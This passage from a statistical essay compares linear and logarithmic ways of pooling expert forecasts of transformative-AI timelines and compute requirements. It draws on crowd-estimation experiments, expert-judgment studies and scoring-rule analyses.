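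The logarithmic pool also preserves some distribution shapes, and it gives the same result on either scale. It turns the two exponentials into another exponential, with a mean of 18 years, normals into a normal, and lognormals into a lognormal. Someone who only wants to preserve these shapes therefore doesn't need quantile averaging or a choice of scale.

### What the number is for

Berger and Casella also show that each mean is a least-squares estimate on its own scale. The value a that minimises

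[h(x₁) − h(a)]² + … + [h(xₙ) − h(a)]²

is the mean that the transform-and-undo recipe gives for h. On the linear scale, reporting 10 years instead of 5 is as bad a mistake as reporting 50 instead of 45. On the logarithmic scale, it is as bad as reporting 90 instead of 45.

This suggests choosing the scale that matches how mistakes cost money. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a monitoring team until the event arrives. Its expected cost is $1 million times the mean wait in years. For Ana and Ben, the mean is 36.25 years under both the linear pool and linear quantile averaging, but 21.75 years under log-scale quantile averaging. If the linear pool is right, a company that budgets with the logarithmic figure will set aside $14.5 million too little on average.

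People who pool forecasts have argued online about whether the purpose of a forecast should determine the pooling rule. The best argument against this is that the group needs one distribution that represents its beliefs, from which anyone can then calculate the expected cost of any plan. If the purpose determined the rule, the same group would have several beliefs about the same event. The company's budget office, averaging quantiles on the linear scale, would put the chance of arrival within 15 years at 30%, while its safety office, averaging on the logarithmic scale, would put it at 50%. If a ticket paid $100 for arrival within 15 years, an outsider could buy one from the budget office for $31, sell it to the safety office for $49, and make $18 from the company whatever happened.

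With the linear pool, the order doesn't matter. For any cost function c, the expected cost under the pool is the weighted average of the forecasters' own expected costs:

E[c(T)] = w₁E₁[c(T)] + … + wₙEₙ[c(T)].

Quantile averaging on a scale g is guaranteed to give the same expected cost as the linear pool only if the cost is a straight-line function of g. The argument from purpose therefore amounts to choosing a scale so that one particular cost matches the linear pool's. A user who wants that match could use the linear pool itself, which also gets every other cost right by the same standard.

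The premise about costs is also doubtful for compute. A's and B's linear pool has a mean of about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, but nobody will ever pay for that much, because developers stop when the money runs out. Under the linear pool, a developer who trains until the system works or the total reaches 10³⁰ FLOP would expect to use about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nearly all of that comes from the 53% chance of hitting the limit, and the far tail that dominates the arithmetic mean has no effect on it. It is more realistic to assume that costs grow steadily with the number of years, at least for a few decades.

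Using squared error is also a choice. Dietrich and List describe a family of rules that minimise the sum of the distances from the individual estimates, each raised to the power q. The result is the average when q is 2, and the median when q is 1 and the number of forecasters is odd. The median minimises the total distance on every increasing scale, so a user who thinks a ten-year mistake is twice as bad as a five-year one, rather than four times as bad, doesn't have to choose between years and logarithms.

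### Answers that are far too large or too small

One enormous answer can ruin an arithmetic mean, as the survey mean of 784,000 years showed. Taking logarithms shrinks the effect of such an answer but gives more influence to very small ones. The table shows how many years the pooled median of Ana's and Ben's forecasts moves for each year that one of them adds to their own median. The figures are for small changes.

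| Scale | Pooled median, years | Effect of Ana's extra year | Effect of Ben's extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root | 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Logarithmic | 15 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Rates | 9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

On the linear scale, adding a year to Ana's answer moves the pooled forecast as much as adding a year to Ben's. On the logarithmic scale, a forecaster's influence per year is inversely proportional to their own answer, so Ana, whose answer is a ninth of Ben's, has nine times his influence. On the scale of rates, she has 81 times his influence.

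Which kind of mistake is more likely depends on the quantity. Suppose ten people all estimate a compute requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, but one of them mistypes the exponent as 43. The arithmetic mean rises to 10⁴², while the geometric mean rises only to 8 × 10³⁴. If the mistyped exponent is 25 instead, the arithmetic mean falls by a tenth and the geometric mean falls to about 1.3 × 10³³. Averaging on a logarithmic scale therefore limits both errors to the same factor of about eight, while averaging on a linear scale leaves the result almost unchanged by the low error but makes it useless after the high one, which favours logarithms for compute.

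Choosing a scale is harder for waiting times than for training compute, because a wait can be zero, while training always requires some compute. A forecaster can reasonably give a 10% quantile of a few weeks. On the logarithmic scale, rounding such a short wait may change the pooled forecast more than if another forecaster rethought the whole question. Analysts can reduce this effect by adding a constant before taking logarithms, or by using square roots instead, but each adjustment introduces another number to justify.

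Robustness is also an advantage only if extreme answers are mistakes. Ben may forecast a long wait because he knows about an obstacle that nobody else has noticed, and a rule that shrinks his influence would then discount the most useful opinion on the panel. An analyst who has reason to trust him can give his forecast more weight. Otherwise, Dietrich and List's defence of the median is attractive. With an odd number of forecasters, the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. If a few of Galton's visitors had guessed that the ox weighed a million pounds, his median would not have changed.

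### Ignorance about the size

Someone who knows nothing about how long an event will take should perhaps give the same probability to a wait of 1 to 10 years as to a wait of 10 to 100. A person who doesn't even know the right order of magnitude would assign the same probabilities to the length of the wait in days as to its length in years. The probability of a wait between a and b must then equal the probability of a wait between ca and cb, for every positive c. The only density that meets this condition is proportional to 1/x, which is uniform on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane recommend this log-uniform distribution as a background for answers that span many orders of magnitude. If ignorance is uniform in logarithms, the argument goes, logarithms are also the natural scale for pooling.

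The area under 1/x is infinite, so anyone using this prior has to set limits, and the limits can determine the answer. Suppose that the yearly chance of arrival is constant, that nobody knows the mean wait m, and that 70 years have passed since 1956 without arrival. Those years are strong evidence against small values of m but hardly any against large ones. If the prior for m is proportional to 1/m up to a limit of 10,000 years, the median for m is about 1,000 years. Raising the limit to a million years raises the median to about 11,000.

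For calendar dates, ignorance could just as well mean having no idea where on the calendar the event lies. The probability of an interval should then stay the same when the interval moves by c years, which implies a density that is uniform in years. No density satisfies both conditions, so the forecaster must decide whether the starting date is meaningful, the same question that measurement theory left open.

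Even a good argument about priors doesn't transfer to pooling. Forecasters have already combined their priors with evidence by the time they give a distribution. If an analyst treats their answers as evidence about the true value θ, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ).

The prior is the first factor on the right, and the averaging comes from the second, which describes how forecasters err. Suppose Ana's and Ben's medians have independent lognormal errors with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The median for θ is then 15 years, their geometric mean, if the prior is uniform in logarithms, and 19 years if it is uniform in years. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 10 years, a prior uniform in years gives a peak at 25 years, the arithmetic mean. Switching to the prior uniform in logarithms, which is proportional to 1/x, moves the main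 peak only to about 23.

The pattern of errors therefore matters more than the prior here, and the difference grows as forecasters are added. With eight independent forecasters and the same lognormal errors, changing the prior would move the median by only 6%. Ignorance might be a reason to add a vague prior to the pool as one more opinion, but not to average the other forecasts in logarithms.

### Doing without a scale

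For compute, the arguments from errors and robustness both favour logarithms over FLOP. For waiting times, the argument from errors is weak, and exponential curves stay exponential on either scale. Small answers are a problem in logarithms, as large ones are in years. An analyst who can't defend either scale for a panel's dates could choose a pooling rule that doesn't depend on scale.

The linear pool gives the same result on either scale, and it has other advantages. The probability it gives any event is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, and the same holds for expected costs. It can also include forecasters who think the event being forecast may never happen. Schulz and Lerch cite proofs that, under several standard scoring rules, the pool scores at least as well as its members do on average.

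The linear pool's main drawback is excess width, as Yu, Taylor and Meng also warn in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. This can happen even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose the logarithm of the requirement is the sum of two independent unknowns, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first unknown and the other knows the second, so each correctly gives a forecast with a variance of 1. The midpoint of their forecasts draws on what both know, so its error has a variance of only 0.5. The linear pool has an average variance of 1.5, which is three times too large. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1, which is also too large but less so.

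Schulz and Lerch correct such errors in quantile averages by adding a constant and letting the weights sum to something other than one. They fit both adjustments to past forecasts. This works for wind gusts, which they forecast repeatedly, but there is no series of past arrivals of transformative AI to fit the adjustments to.

The median of the forecasters' values avoids much of the width but ignores how far away the other forecasters are. With Ana, Ben and Carla on the panel, Ben could raise his median from 45 years to 4,500 without changing the pooled median of 6 years. With an odd number of forecasters, the pooled value at each probability level is also always one forecaster's value rather than a compromise. Three compute estimates of 10²⁸, 10²⁹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP give 10²⁹, and if the middle forecaster raises her estimate to 10⁴⁰, the pooled estimate also rises by eleven orders of magnitude.

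The logarithmic pool is narrower than the linear pool and treats evidence consistently, but any forecaster who gives an outcome zero probability rules it out of the pooled forecast, as Ana's forecast did with Ben's later dates. An analyst who chooses this pool should therefore ask forecasters whether they mean exactly zero, since in a quick survey many may only mean "very unlikely".

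## What data show about linear and logarithmic averaging

Several research groups have asked crowds to estimate numbers whose true values the researchers knew, which allows a direct comparison of linear and logarithmic averages for single numbers. There is less evidence about whole distributions, and the results depend on how the researchers scored the forecasts.

### Crowds and single numbers

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland and paid them for answers within 40% of the truth. The table shows the averages of the students' first answers, which they gave before seeing anyone else's. The last column shows where the truth lies between the two means on a logarithmic scale, with 0% at the geometric mean and 100% at the arithmetic mean.

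| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median | Position of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 | 11% |
| Border with Italy, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 | 44% |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 | 18% |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 | 8% |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 | 63% |
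| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 | 14% |

The arithmetic mean was too high on all six questions, by factors from 1.6 to almost 15. The geometric mean was too low on all six, but never by more than a factor of 2.3. The median was also always too low, and was closer than the geometric mean only on the question about Zurich. The arithmetic mean would have been even further off if Lorenz and colleagues had not excluded some extreme answers. One student, who had apparently confused metres with kilometres, gave answers 1,000 times larger than the next largest.

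A blog post, *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds*, objected that the crowd appears wise only because of the switch to the geometric mean. The objection has some merit, because the comparison changed the measure of error along with the average. Lorenz and colleagues reported that the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual answer in only 21% of cases, with distance measured in the original units, while the average of the logarithms was closer in 77%, with distance measured in logarithms. On the question about rapes, the geometric mean is closer in the original units (354 too low, against 378 too high), but the arithmetic mean is closer in ratio (too high by a factor of 1.6, against too low by a factor of 2.2). On the other five questions, the geometric mean is closer by either measure, so the result mostly holds.

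A larger experiment gave less support to logarithmic averaging. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked 812 people to estimate the number of objects in a jar. Each person saw one of five jars, which held 54, 139, 659, 5,897 or 27,852 objects, and 602 people saw the jar of 659. The answers were roughly lognormal for every jar. The arithmetic mean was too high for four jars and the median was too low for four, and neither was consistently more accurate.

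Kao and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers. If J is the true number, the natural logarithms of the guesses have

mean 0.87 ln J + 0.68 and standard deviation 0.16 ln J − 0.30.

The geometric mean of the guesses, which equals the median when they are lognormal, therefore rises only about 7.4-fold when the number of objects rises tenfold. By these formulas, it is 15% too low for the jar of 659, 36% too low for 5,897 and 48% too low for 27,852. The arithmetic mean is 12%, 16% and 28% too high for the same jars, because the guesses also become more spread out as the number of objects grows. For the jar of 54, the formulas put both means too high.

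For the three largest jars, the true value lies roughly 60% to 75% of the way from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the square roots of lognormal answers and squaring the result gives a value exactly halfway between the two means on that scale. A scale between the square root and the linear one therefore fits the jars best, while a scale close to the logarithm fits most of the Swiss questions best. The answers to the Swiss questions were generally more spread out, and a wide spread distorts the arithmetic mean more than the other averages.

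The geometric mean is too low when most people guess too low, as they tend to do with large quantities. *Crowd control* reports an experiment with a "shifted median" treatment designed to counter this tendency. Kao and colleagues corrected for it by using their formulas to work backwards from the guesses to the true number. For example, if a crowd's median guess is 10,000, the formula for the mean logarithm implies that the jar holds about 18,000 objects. In simulations, each of their three corrected averages beat five standard ones, including the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median, in 58% to 78% of direct comparisons. With real guesses, they needed about 200 guesses about jars of known size before the corrections helped. They cite evidence that similar corrections have improved estimates of city populations, film takings and engineering failure rates.

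We have no comparable set of guesses with which to correct forecasts of AI, and the direction of the bias may also differ. Someone who estimates 10³⁴ FLOP has multiplied factors together and written down an exponent, which has little in common with estimating the contents of a jar by eye. The logarithmic average is always below the linear one, so it offsets part of the error if forecasters tend to overestimate the wait and adds to the error if they tend to underestimate it.

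#### When the logarithms have long tails

The case for averaging logarithms depends on extreme answers being rare on the logarithmic scale. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, the answers to 84% of 32 questions showed no significant departure from a lognormal distribution when tested. But such a test can miss departures in the tails, where answers affect an average most.

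Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017) asked harder questions in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*. They collected 5,394 first answers to 29 questions. Many of the questions were about very large quantities, and the answers to those spanned several orders of magnitude. The logarithms of the answers came closer to a Cauchy distribution than to a bell curve. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of many independent draws is as spread out as a single draw.

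Suppose that the logarithms of people's guesses follow a Cauchy distribution centred on the logarithm of the true value, and that half of the guesses fall within a factor of ten of that value. The geometric mean of 100 guesses will then miss by more than a factor of ten half of the time, just as a single guess does, while the median will be within a factor of about 1.3 half of the time. Jayles and colleagues used the median to measure the group's performance for this reason. The distribution of their data can't be exactly Cauchy, because the researchers set loose limits on the answers people could give and the guesses were slightly skewed towards low values.

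One argument is that the shape of the distribution of answers depends on how much people know. Questions close to everyday intuition, such as ages and dates, should produce something like a bell curve, and questions about which people know almost nothing should produce something like a Cauchy distribution. If that is right, the geometric mean is safest for a panel that knows something about the answer, and the median is better for a panel that is mostly guessing. Forecasters of compute requirements could belong to either group. The median is common in this research. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which gathered more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, used it as one measure of the crowd's answer.

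#### Crowds that talk to each other

AI forecasters usually know one another's views, so the later rounds of the Zurich experiment are relevant too. Every student answered each of the six questions five times. Between rounds, the students saw the average answer of their group of twelve on two questions, all twelve answers on another two, and nothing on the two control questions. When they saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the groups' collective error hardly fell. Their confidence also rose relative to the control questions.

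The arithmetic and geometric means of a panel's answers converge as the answers do. If these linear and logarithmic averages nearly agree, the choice of scale matters little for that panel, but both averages could still be far from the truth.

### What the expert studies compared

The crowd studies pooled single guesses. The largest body of evidence on pooling whole distributions is the 49 expert studies that Cooke reviewed. In these, 530 experts gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 580 test questions from their own fields. The quantile average would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool would fail in 2. At the stricter 0.1% level, the quantile average would fail in 15 and the linear pool in 1.

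These numbers don't show whether linear or logarithmic averaging is better, because Cooke's study never averages the logarithms of the experts' quantiles. One of the three rules he compares averages the quantiles themselves. The other two are linear pools, which average the experts' probabilities, one with equal weights and one with weights based on performance.

Averaging logarithms would probably not have removed the overconfidence. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 1 to 10 and another's from 100 to 1,000. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 50.5 to 505 on the linear scale and from 10 to 100 on the logarithmic scale. Both intervals span a factor of ten, as each expert's does, even though the experts disagree by a factor of 100. A true value of 20 would fall only in the logarithmic interval, 300 only in the linear one, and 5 or 700 in neither. The linear pool, which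 averages the experts' probability distributions, gives an interval from just over 1 to just under 1,000, which contains all four values.

Using logarithms might have improved the results of some studies in the set and worsened others, depending on where the true values lay. Cooke found no way to predict the quantile average's accuracy from a study's features. Accuracy had a rank correlation of only −0.09 with the number of experts and −0.15 with the number of test questions. In one study of oil, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the quantile average and 0.88 for the linear pool. In another study, the p-values were 0.93 and 0.33, respectively.

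Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng list two studies of electricity prices in which averaging probabilities did better and a later one in which averaging quantiles did better. The two methods did equally well for wave heights, and quantile averaging did better for quarterly economic growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng conclude that forecasters must use data to choose a method for each application. The same is probably true of choosing a scale, but few of these comparisons are designed to test that choice.

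### The scale of the score

A comparison of pooling rules needs a measure of error, and most measures have a scale of their own. Suppose that many events follow Ana's forecast in half of the cases and Ben's in the other half, and that nobody can tell in advance which. The linear pool then describes the outcomes exactly, so it has the best expected CRPS, the score based on the squared gap between a forecast's CDF and the outcome's, whether the score is in years or in logarithms. The expected score of any other pool G is worse by

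∫ (G(x) − F(x))² dx,

where F is the linear pool. For the two quantile averages, this comes to:

| Rule | Extra error, scored in years | Extra error, scored in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles, linear scale | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Quantiles, logarithmic scale | 2.0 | 0.04 |

For the same forecasts and outcomes, the linear average scores better when the score is computed in years, and the logarithmic average scores better when it is computed in logarithms. A test of the two scales that uses CRPS in years may therefore reflect the choice of score more than the forecasters.

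The same thing happens with real forecasts. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) scored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022, one to four weeks ahead. They scored each forecast both in its original units and on a logarithmic scale, adding one to each number before taking the logarithm because zero has no logarithm.

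For a single forecast, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales. When Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many weeks and places, the models' relative performance differed considerably between the scales. Missing a peak, when case numbers were high, hurt a model's score most in the original units, while missing a rise from low numbers hurt it more in logarithms. A model that often overshot scored better in logarithms. The hub's combined forecast came first on both scales, so the choice of scale affected only the ranking of the other forecasts.

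The constant added before taking logarithms also matters, as the starting date does for waiting times. With a constant of 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations contributed most to the total score. With a very large constant, locations contributed in nearly the same proportions as without logarithms.

#### A test of how errors grow

Bosse and colleagues also used the data to choose a scale. If errors grow in proportion to the quantity, taking logarithms makes the errors about equally large for small and large quantities. If errors grow with the square root of the quantity, taking square roots does so. They compared the score of each forecast with its median and found that the error grew roughly as

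median^β, with β between 0.83 and 0.89.

A β of 1 would have favoured logarithms, and a β of 0.5 would have favoured square roots. After taking square roots, the typical score for a forecast of 100,000 cases was still more than ten times that for a forecast of 10 cases. After taking logarithms, the two scores differed by a factor of about two.

This is evidence that errors in epidemic forecasts are roughly proportional to the size of the quantity, which is the premise behind using logarithms. It is less direct evidence about pooling, because Bosse and colleagues compared one forecast's error across different places and weeks, not different forecasters' errors about one quantity. But the reason for the pattern may carry over to compute. When a quantity grows exponentially, the error in its logarithm after t years is t times the error in the average growth rate. A forecaster who overestimates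 the growth of training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year will be one order too high after ten years, whatever the starting level. This reasoning applies to forecasts of how much compute developers will use, but errors about the compute requirement need not follow the same pattern, because the requirement is a fixed unknown.

#### Averaging the errors

Even after choosing a score, an analyst has to average it over many questions. Cooke reports the relative error of the pooled medians, which is the distance from the truth divided by the truth:

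| Pooled median | Arithmetic mean of errors | Geometric mean of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the linear pool | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Average of the experts' medians | 1,472 | 0.63 |

The linear pool does better in both columns, by a factor of almost 400 in one and about 1.5 in the other. The errors of the averaged medians have a standard deviation of about 33,300. With 580 questions and a mean of 1,472, the spread can be that large only if a single question accounts for most of the total. The first column therefore mostly shows how much one enormous answer can affect a linear average, and the second is a better guide to the typical question.

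A single exact forecast brings the geometric mean of errors to zero, however bad the other forecasts are. Bosse and colleagues warn of a similar problem with taking the logarithm of the CRPS when scoring distributions. In their simulations, this gave overconfident forecasts the best scores. They recommend converting the forecasts and outcomes to logarithms before scoring, which keeps the incentive to report honest beliefs.

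The logarithmic score avoids the question of scale, but it requires a density at the true value, which forecasters who give only a few quantiles don't supply. It also heavily penalizes forecasts that gave the outcome almost no probability.

### Measured waiting times

Psychologists have pooled waiting times for decades in experiments on how quickly people react. They usually want to find the shape of the distribution, because different theories of mental processes predict different shapes. One person rarely provides enough trials, so they combine samples from several people or sessions.

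Pooling all the measurements can distort the shape of the distribution. If a person gives 60 reaction times in one session and, after practice, 60 faster ones in the next, the combined sample will be too spread out and may have two peaks. Averaging the quantiles of the two sessions avoids this when the distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch.

In *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape*, Sternberg (2023) used samples from distributions of known shape to compare quantile averaging and a related method, which averages the measurements within matching bins, with two new methods. One of the new methods, linear-transform pooling, shifts and stretches the samples so that they can be pooled without distorting their shape. Both older methods did substantially worse than the new ones. With samples of realistic size, quantile averaging was inadequate even when the underlying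 distributions had the same shape. Sternberg also doubts that practice changes only the location and spread of reaction times.

The poor results for small samples don't apply directly to AI forecasts, because forecasters state quantiles rather than estimate them from a few dozen measurements. Sternberg's doubt about a common shape is still relevant, because two forecasters who expect different obstacles will often give curves that can't be made to match by shifting or stretching.

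A more basic difference is the purpose of the pooling. Two people can have different distributions of reaction times, and a researcher who averages their quantiles is describing a typical person. Ana and Ben, however, disagree about a single event, and at least one of them is far off. A method that describes a typical forecaster well could still give a poor forecast of the event.

### Few outcomes for AI

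There are no outcomes yet for transformative AI, and even the first one would be little help in choosing a scale. If Ana and Ben's event arrives within 15 years, or between years 25 and 45, log-scale quantile averaging will have given the actual date 1.7 times the density that linear averaging did. If it arrives between years 15 and 25, linear averaging will have given the date 1.5 times the density that log-scale averaging did, and between years 45 and 75, 2.4 times. Ratios of this size are weak evidence for either rule. Only an arrival after year 75 would be decisive, since the log-scale average gives no probability to such dates.

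Linear and logarithmic pooling of Samotsvety's eight forecasts give medians less than two years apart, so an arrival near either date would not help distinguish between the two methods.

Smaller milestones will supply more outcomes, but scoring only those that have arrived can favor the logarithmic average even when the linear one is correct. Suppose a panel makes forecasts like Ana's and Ben's for 100 milestones, and the linear quantile average describes the true waits exactly. After 15 years, about 30 of the milestones will have arrived. If an analyst scores only those 30, the logarithmic median of 15 years will be closer to every one of them than the linear median of 25 years, because the milestones that arrive late are still missing from the data.

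To avoid this bias, the analyst can score the probability of arrival within 15 years for all 100 milestones. The linear average gave 30% and the logarithmic average gave 50%, so 30 arrivals would favour the linear average. This test requires the panel to record its forecasts for every milestone at the start, including those that may take decades.
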